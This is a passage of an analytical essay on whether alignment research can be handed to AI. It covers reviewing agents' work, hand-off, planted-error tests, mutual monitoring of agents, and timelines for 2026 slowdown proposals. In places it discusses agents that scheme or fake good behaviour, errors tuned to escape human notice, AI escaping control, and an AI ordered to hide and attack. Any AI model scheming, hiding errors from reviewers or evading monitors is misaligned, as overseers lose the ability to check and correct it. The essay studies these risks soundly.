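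He thinks developers can often avoid the problem. They can already measure progress in several areas, for example with the PGR or with audits in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. In other areas they could write a detailed marking scheme, let agents try to score well on it, and revise it until it is hard to cheat. If agents have poor research taste, so that they misjudge which questions are worth pursuing, developers could train them on examples of good taste. They could also let agents try many ideas, including dull ones, then keep the interesting results and have agents replicate them many times.

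Replication is a good defence against chance results, but it does much less against a shared assumption, because ten replications by the same model can all rest on that assumption, just as ten papers by the model can. Keeping only the interesting results also makes persuasive mistakes more likely to survive.

Leike's point about researchers' time is more convincing. Decisions that need taste take up a very small part of his team's working hours. Suppose they take 5 percent and AI does the rest of the work. A researcher who used to spend two hours a week on such decisions could spend forty and give each one twenty times as much thought. But this helps only if the company doesn't use the extra time to run twenty times as many projects.

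Leike also argues that his team will be able to understand the work of a human-level system because alignment research is their own field. This argument works well for the first automated researcher, but it doesn't show that people will understand the work of the fifth or tenth, and by then they would be relying on earlier assessments.

A commenter on the essay objected that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, and that a field staffed by copies of one model would lose this protection. Leike agreed that this is a real worry, but he expects people to keep judging the important results for some time and to change the agents' instructions when they notice a shared error. He thinks most of the small judgements inside a project don't matter much. That is probably true, but in the ten papers a single assumption mattered more than everything else combined.

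### Using experiments to check arguments

Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that some types of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's error rate. Most of what he calls normal science has no single number to improve, but experiments can still test its claims. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, has neither a number nor experiments, so people evaluate it by thinking and arguing about it, without ever seeing the answer.

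He believes that people have judged normal science well but conceptual research rather badly, since disagreements in philosophy can last for centuries. Much alignment research is normal science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating that part. Other parts are conceptual, including overall strategies, descriptions of how AI might go wrong, and arguments that a system is safe.

He proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to improve how people judge everything else. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people evaluate work that is too hard for them alone. For example, people might split a question into easier parts, or listen to two AI systems argue opposite sides. Agents could also develop better tools for reading a model's internal workings, and test whether those tools can find a scheme that researchers have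 planted. People could then use the tested methods to judge the conceptual work.

Carlsmith is cautious about how much people can check by dividing up the work and hearing AI systems debate it. A large team of untrained people, for example, could not judge a new piece of string theory this way. He therefore also wants researchers to study how an AI behaves in areas where nobody can check its work.

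Bowkis and colleagues point out difficulties with both approaches. A developer that wants an agent to design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest might train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent has learned to predict the wrong thing. Nor can anyone measure how well the skill has carried over without a way to judge the final experiment. The other approach is to split up the problem. In a debate, a claim usually breaks down into logical steps, and a judge can check one of them, but a safety assessment breaks down into probabilities that depend on each other, and no existing method combines them satisfactorily.

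Carlsmith agrees that an assessment is partly conceptual, since someone has to turn many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do this for an alignment MVP without major new ideas. That seems reasonable for a system about as capable as its reviewers, but it is much less clear for the system's successors.

The two sides would run many of the same experiments next. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions that experts can answer and other people can't, or on research finished after the model's training data ends. In both cases somebody knows the answer, so researchers can find out which methods help people judge work that is beyond them. If some methods worked, Carlsmith's plan would be more credible, but everyone would still have to guess whether those methods also work on questions that no expert can answer.

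### The client and the expert

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth doubts that better AI would solve this problem. He cites a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven perpendicular red lines, some in green ink, and doesn't understand the expert's explanation of why this is impossible. Wentworth thinks that when people outsource mental work they couldn't do themselves, their own ignorance is usually the main obstacle. With alignment research, the human researchers would be the client.

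In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has proposed. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and finds, correctly, that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their manager rightly concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive them, and so trusts the answer. Nobody notices that an answer produced this way has nothing to do with what will actually happen. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

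An ignorant client also can't tell a real expert from a confident fool, so they may hire the wrong one. The equivalent for an AI developer is rewarding the wrong behaviour in training. Trial and error doesn't help either, because people only fix the failures they notice. Wentworth advises anyone who hopes to hand alignment research to AI to learn more about the subject first, especially the hardest parts, since even a partial understanding would help.

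A reviewer whose comments were published with the essay replies, as Leike does, that checking an idea is easier than inventing one. If that were false, someone who solved alignment completely could never convince anyone else, and the reviewer doubts that the world works like that. People also delegate mental work all the time, since most office jobs consist of it.

These replies show that the objection is too strong as a general rule. Alignment researchers are less helpless than the client in the video, and in the Princeton trial they easily recognised that the agents' papers were poor. But those researchers had spent months on the same questions. Wentworth is concerned with aligning systems much more capable than people, and he doesn't think experience with present models makes anyone an expert in that. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of what researchers learn from today's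 models will still apply to later ones, since they are fairly well-informed clients if most of it does.

### Passing the work to AI

So far, people have at least been able to reject the research. They may eventually reach what Carlsmith calls hand-off, the point after which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe and sound.

Hand-off differs from an alignment MVP, which is only a level of ability. A company could have an MVP for years and still have people check its work. A company could also reach hand-off without deciding to. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher whose ideas helped shape the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, gave an example in 2025. If agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, each worth four hours of human work, people may still press the button to approve the results, but they can't keep up. A hundred reviewers working eight hours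 a day would have less than five minutes for each task.

Clymer asks when passing the work to AI would be safer than keeping people in charge. He points out that human supervisors also make mistakes and leak secrets. His two conditions are that the agents must be more trustworthy than the people they replace and more capable in every respect that matters for the work.

He expects capability to be fairly easy to check. Developers could interview the agents as they would job applicants, and watch how they perform in ordinary work. They could also leave recent research out of the training data and see whether the agents rediscover it.

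Trustworthiness is harder. For Clymer, it means that the agents are about as safe as they appear in tests and will remain so until they have finished the work. He offers four arguments that a developer could combine:

- The agents are not faking good behaviour, they have behaved well on similar work, and they will keep testing each other as the work becomes harder.
- The agents monitor each other so closely that several would have to misbehave at almost the same time to do any harm. Clymer compares this to a hated dictator who stays in power because his opponents can't coordinate.
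- Before the hand-off, AI researchers under human supervision have studied whether it is wise, for so long that further study would hardly change the answer.
- The agents have something to gain from behaving well, such as a reward for reporting others that misbehave.

Clymer considers close monitoring a fragile protection, useful mainly as an addition to alignment. Monitoring and his argument that the agents will keep each other safe both fail if the agents all go wrong together, which could happen if one persuasive bad idea spread through a whole population of copies. Bowkis and colleagues find the same weakness in the evidence.

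His standard is also relative. The agents have to be at least as safe as people would be in the same job, which could be true even if both were likely to fail. His conditions can therefore help a developer choose between agents and people, but not decide whether to go ahead with a more capable system at all.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers full deference, in which AI systems do almost all the work of building their successors and make the strategic decisions. Redwood says such systems must avoid scheming, have good judgement on confusing questions where no experiment will correct their mistakes, and use that judgement for people's benefit even when nobody can check. Redwood would defer to systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed, because it expects more capable ones to be harder to align.

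Redwood and Clymer both hope that the first systems, if they are good enough but not perfect, will make their successors more aligned and wiser than themselves. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push. Redwood calls the same idea a "Basin of Good Deference" and is fairly confident that something like it exists, but is unsure how hard it is to get into.

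The idea makes a large difference to the chain of ten assessments. With a constant 5 percent chance of a mistake at each generation, the chance of getting through all ten without one is about 60 percent. If the chance of a mistake starts at 5 percent but halves with each generation, because each agent improves the methods it inherits, the chance of getting through rises to about 90 percent. If the work becomes harder faster than the agents improve, and the chance of a mistake rises by one percentage point each generation, the chance of getting through falls to about 37 percent. Nobody has evidence yet on which of these last two cases is closer to the truth.

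### Testing the reviewers

People could at least test how well they catch errors. A 2026 blog post, *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, describes a proposal to give AI safety researchers faulty work, or a faulty model, without telling them about the faults. If the researchers miss fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to catch subtle ones. The test has to be blind because people who know there is an error look harder for it.

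The post's author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form and is not seriously pursuing it. In the closest existing experiment, researchers tampered with a model and asked several teams to find out how. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar but larger experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help.

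Such a test could give a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors in a set of papers, along with 8 unplanted ones. If the two kinds are equally hard to spot, the reviewers catch about 80 percent of errors, so the papers probably had about 10 unplanted errors, of which about 2 remain. The real number could easily be higher, because people can plant only errors they can think of, and an agent trained on human approval makes the errors people don't notice.

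When a developer tests reviewers with planted errors, a bad result would be more informative than a good one. If the reviewers missed half of the errors, the developer would know that its assessments were unreliable. Finding all of them would show only that the reviewers can catch errors of that kind.

### The four tests

A reliable assessment protects people only if the developer acts on it. If the assessment correctly shows that Agent N+1 is probably scheming, the developer has no new agent to use and may have to stop while its rivals continue. A good assessment of one company's agents also doesn't protect people from agents that another company releases without one.

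Aligning an agent slightly more capable than the last is a smaller task than aligning a superintelligence in one step. But the developer has to repeat the task many times, and each time needs an honest estimate of a risk that nobody can measure directly. This moves much of the difficulty from finding alignment methods to judging the evidence that they work. If people give up checking altogether, they need agents with better judgement than their own, which the original proposal for an alignment MVP did not require.

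Careful checking takes time at every step. If each of ten assessments took six weeks, the developer would spend more than a year on them, even if AI did all the other research instantly. The developer could save time by letting agents review each other, but would then reach hand-off sooner.

Success is hardest to check in this plan because the assessment itself is supposed to verify it. The developer can look for evidence that rests on different assumptions, and could ask outsiders to repeat the assessment with another company's model. This should remove some shared errors, but models from different companies learn from much of the same human writing, and their reviewers have mostly read the same papers.

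## How much time the lower bars need, and the 2026 proposals to slow down

Assessing ten generations of AI carefully can take more than a year, and a less careful rival may build something dangerous in that time. A proposal can therefore lower the bar on performance without extending the deadline.

### A condition on dates

Take a developer that has just built an AI able to do alignment research. It will finish in time if

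D + W/s + A ≤ L + B

The left side is the time the plan takes, and the right side is the time available. Everything is in months except s.

- D is the delay from making the AI safe enough to use.
- W is the alignment research still to do, at human pace.
- s is the number of times faster the research goes with AI.
- A is the time other developers need to adopt the result.
- L is the lead over the nearest dangerous rival.
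- B is the extra time gained by slowing rivals down.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. In every row D is 2 months, A is 1 and L is 2.

| Research left (W) | What AI speeds up | Months needed in all | Smallest sufficient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | All of it, tenfold | 9 | 7 |
| 60 months | Four fifths of it, tenfold | 19.8 | About 18 |
| 60 months | Four fifths of it, to no time at all | 15 | 13 |
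| 120 months | All of it, tenfold | 15 | 13 |

In the first row, five years of research shrinks to six months, and the developer still needs seven months more than its lead provides. In the second, a fifth of the work takes twelve months however fast the AI is, which more than doubles the time needed. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists retraining models from scratch and running experiments that need a lot of compute among the possible limits on how fast AI could improve AI. Alignment researchers also train models and run experiments, so they should expect similar limits. In the third row, even an infinitely fast research AI saves only about five months compared with the second. At that point the developer gains more by finding research that needs fewer slow experiments than by speeding up the AI.

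Nobody knows W, and the answer depends heavily on whether it is 120 months or 600. The condition also assumes that the developer doesn't build the dangerous system itself.

For other lower bars, different terms matter most. A developer that wants to destroy the world's chips needs little further research once its AI is safe to use, so nearly all of its time goes into D. Building the brain scanner would take at least six months, three times the lead in the example, and the emulated researchers could not start until it was finished. The global halt that MIRI wants would make B so large that the other terms would hardly matter.

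### How long the leads are

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the gap between American AI companies seldom exceeds a few months and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. He was explaining why a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to make leads look short. But Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, quotes his later remark that this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

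Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to L. Companies have unreleased models that may be well ahead of their public ones. The second-best company may also be as careful as the best, in which case the nearest *dangerous* rival is further behind. A thief who copied a leading model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would remove the whole lead at once. Anthropic says it is using its delay partly to make such theft harder.

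How much time a lead provides also depends on how fast everyone is moving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought AI itself caused much of this speedup, and other companies can use AI too. A rival that would need six months to reach the leader's present position at the old pace would need only three at the new one.

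METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade. That would be worse for alignment, because much alignment research is messy. Dangerous abilities could then arrive twice as fast while researchers learn to control them hardly any faster.

### What the 2026 proposals would add

By the summer of 2026 many people at the AI companies wanted more time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement that AI development may soon have to slow down, although any laboratory that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. The proposals differ in how much time they could provide and in whose consent they need.

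| Proposal | What it could add to B | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| A company pauses by itself | Nothing, unless rivals follow | The company |
| Governments develop tools for a later slowdown | Nothing yet | The United States, then other countries |
| Outside evaluators work inside each company | Nothing directly | Each company, or a legislature |
| Every laboratory waits before using a new model to build the next | At most two or three months per model | The US Congress |
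| The United States and China both limit the pace | Perhaps a year or two | Both governments |

A company that pauses alone adds nothing to B, because its rivals keep working. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and, the Associated Press reported, announced a wider pause in September. Anthropic then postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage, by at least six weeks. If the developer in the example is delayed by six weeks before it has its research AI, and no rival slows down, L falls from two months to half a month and the required B rises from 7 months to 8.5.

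The company can still use the time for safety work. Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that over 100 Anthropic staff are moving to safety, and anything useful they finish reduces W. A pause can also keep the company from becoming the dangerous developer, a serious benefit after that summer's incidents. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, which makes up for some of the delay.

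Anthropic had pledged to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. According to *What's Happening Now*, an unsigned news summary, the new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching rivals' safety efforts. The new policy protects L, but it doesn't promise a pause in a close race, when companies have the most reason to cut corners.

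Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its successors might escape human control. Around the time it came out, in June, the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing down. Scientific American reports two conditions: the other leading laboratories would have to take part, and they would have to prove credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead". METR's finding that the company had roughly doubled its pace is some evidence for his view, though the November delay, which Anthropic made without its rivals, is some evidence against it.

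In July, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly supports the request but points out that it would not change the pace of development now. The letter therefore adds nothing to B by itself. It could still matter a great deal, because governments will probably be too late if they wait until they need a slowdown to start building ways to verify one.

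In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted AI companies to accept outside evaluators with employee-level access, and companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on progress. He also wanted governments to seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In the table of invented cases, one extra year is enough only in the first row, and two years are enough in all four.

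Gaining that much time would require a large slowdown. If developers would reach the critical level in 12 months at their current speed, they must work at half that speed to gain one year and at a third of it to gain two. If they would reach it in six months, they must work at a third of their current speed to gain one year and at a fifth to gain two. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. By METR's estimate, halving the pace would return Anthropic to roughly its speed of a year earlier, so it is less extreme than it sounds. Slowing to a fifth of the current speed would be much harder to defend to investors.

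He also explains why he did not want a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. A month gained now should therefore reduce W more than a month gained in 2023, which would have reduced it very little. This is a good argument for slowing down late, but waiting for better models to study also means waiting until they are more dangerous.

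### Laws, limits and waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei asks for American legislation that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit the models to outside tests and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would block models that became more capable without becoming correspondingly safer.

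According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants every leading laboratory, as a speed limit, to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, during which its staff may use the model for alignment and security but not to make future models more capable. Gaining the seven months in the first example would require a rival to go through three waits of 90 days or four of 60. The actual gain would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working on the next system during the waits.

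If the law had the same exception for safety work, it would hold back capability research while alignment research continued, which is what a lower bar requires. But Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety work. Even an honest company would find this hard to decide, since some alignment methods also make AI more capable.

Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and also calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI. A cap on capability could help more than a delay, since researchers would have to align only the systems below it. But developers would first have to agree on where to set the cap and how to measure capability, and any state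 that ignored the cap would gain more each year that the others complied.

American rules alone could add only a limited amount to B. Even if they stopped every American rival, the leader would have only until a Chinese developer caught up, which Amodei estimates rarely takes more than 12 months. If the leader was two months ahead of its American rivals, B could then be at most about 10 months. The nine months in the first row would fit only if the Chinese developer was at least nine months behind, and none of the other rows would fit at all. These limits assume the best case, because the rules would also slow the leader, and any slowing before it had its research AI would reduce its lead over China.

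AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nevertheless suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules. That seems sensible, because a government that cannot slow its own companies has little to offer another government in return. The paper defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed in a jurisdiction, which can be one country or many. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on China, which could lengthen the American lead but may make an agreement with China harder.

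Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The concern about authoritarian states would then no longer apply, and the case against pausing would depend largely on the belief that safe development is possible, which thezvi says Amodei does not explain.

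### Checking that developers have slowed down

Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. METR's study, which was separate from that programme, shows some of what outsiders can learn. Its researchers saw internal data and interviewed staff. They could confidently rule out growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration, but disagreed among themselves about some of the findings.

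The public learned less than METR did, because Anthropic redacted much of the report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A report that helps rivals catch up does reduce L, but the redactions mean that the public must trust evaluators who depend on the company for access. thezvi writes that the laboratories have so far not given full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

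It is even harder for outsiders to confirm a single delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the pretraining run or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. The best evidence is the October prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, which already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A company that lies in a prospectus can face legal consequences, so Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something. A law that punished false statements about training schedules could provide the same kind of evidence more generally, at least in countries with independent courts.

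The American government's response has been mixed. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials got OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) found no formal agreement to slow down, but described a White House plan to vet leading models before their wide release. A voluntary accord with AI companies and a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents followed in September. According to Amodei, the accord supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. Chan and Huamani describe the general policy as encouraging the companies to police themselves.

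These measures deal mostly with releases and accidents. A company that can't release a model may still use it internally to build the next one, so a delayed release adds little to B. Amodei's proposed risk assessments would cover this gap, since UA.News reports that companies would have to make them before training a model, before using it internally and before selling it.

### Whether success would last

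A developer that meets the condition has a method for aligning AI, but other people can still build AI without it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a way this could end in disaster even if every AI does what its owner wants. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The first aligned systems will probably follow the orders of the people who control them, since this seems easier to achieve than giving an AI good values and suits those people better.
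2. If AI advances fairly slowly, these systems won't be able to melt all rival chips. Their owners could try hacking and constant monitoring, but this might fail or lead to a nuclear war, so they may hesitate.
3. More and more groups will then own an AI that can improve itself.
4. Eventually one owner will order an AI to hide, grow stronger and attack before anyone else does.

The risk of an attack depends heavily on how many actors own a dangerous AI. The nuclear standoff has lasted for decades, but with only nine participants. If each AI owner had a 1 percent chance of starting an attack in any year, the yearly chance of at least one attack would be about 9 percent with nine owners and about 63 percent with a hundred. The 1 percent is invented, and the real figure could be much lower, but even a low figure becomes dangerous if thousands of people have such an AI.

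One commenter sees a contradiction in the argument. If the first attacker can defeat everyone else and stay in power, a responsible owner can do the same, so a pivotal act must be possible. If nobody can do that, the attacker can't win for long either. The author replies that an act can be possible but bloody, so decent owners would put it off and the worst owner would act first. This answers the objection but changes the claim, because the obstacle is now the owners' reluctance rather than the weakness of their AI. The author later decided that the first groups would probably attempt such an act anyway, and hoped for a joint version in which leading governments declare a moratorium, use their AI to enforce it and share the benefits widely.

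The argument also depends on attack being easier than defence. Eli Tyre says that the need for a pre-emptive act depends on whether future weapons favour the attacker or the more intelligent side, and whether people can develop and use them cheaply or quietly. If defence is cheap, many owners could coexist. If a small group could secretly build a decisive weapon, an alignment method would protect people only as long as something stopped that group, so monitoring would have to continue after the research ended.

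An aligned system that is far enough ahead might be able to protect people by detecting and stopping attacks, without first needing a treaty or anyone's agreement. Kokotajlo considers an alignment method that produces weaker and more expensive systems than its competitors. These disadvantages don't matter in his sudden future, where an AI above a certain level improves itself extremely fast, as long as the aligned system reaches that level first. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* includes a guess that software might improve perhaps ten times as fast once AI could fully automate AI research. A two-month lead could then become 20 months of ordinary progress by the time the nearest rival could also automate the research.

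If the leader uses the two months to improve its AI, it does so before the alignment research is finished, but if it uses them for that research, it doesn't pull ahead. Dividing its computing power between the two would make each take longer. This plan works best if aligning the first system is most of the alignment work, because the system could then improve itself safely from the start. Amodei says that this is not Anthropic's strategy, and that its "Race to the Top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wants Anthropic to set an example that rivals copy, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

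### The four tests

Extra time is enough only if researchers use it well and the result stays in use afterwards. A very long delay could also weaken the case for a lower bar. Kokotajlo points out that with more time, more designs appear, and small differences in cost and performance have a greater effect on which ones win. An expensive aligned system might do well in a two-year race but lose in a twenty-year one, and he suggests hoping for a moderate race.

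Slowing down requires hardly any new alignment technique, but it does require agreement, and Christiano wanted alignment researchers to leave the rest of the world as little to agree on as possible. A speed limit would require less from governments than a global halt, but it may be harder to define. Inspectors can see whether a large training run is happening, whereas METR needed weeks of privileged access to estimate how fast one company was improving.

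A slowdown also has a deadline. If Amodei's fear in September 2026 was accurate, the dangerous swarm could become possible between March and September 2027. A law that Congress passed in late 2027 would then be too late to prevent it, and a treaty would probably take longer. Voluntary steps can begin sooner, but the companies that take them are the least likely to be the nearest dangerous rival.

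Inspectors with enough access could probably confirm that a company was keeping to a waiting period, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the time had made the next model safer. Six weeks later, Anthropic can count the vulnerabilities it has fixed (more than 18,000 so far, according to UA.News), but it has no similar count of the ways its next model might still be misaligned.
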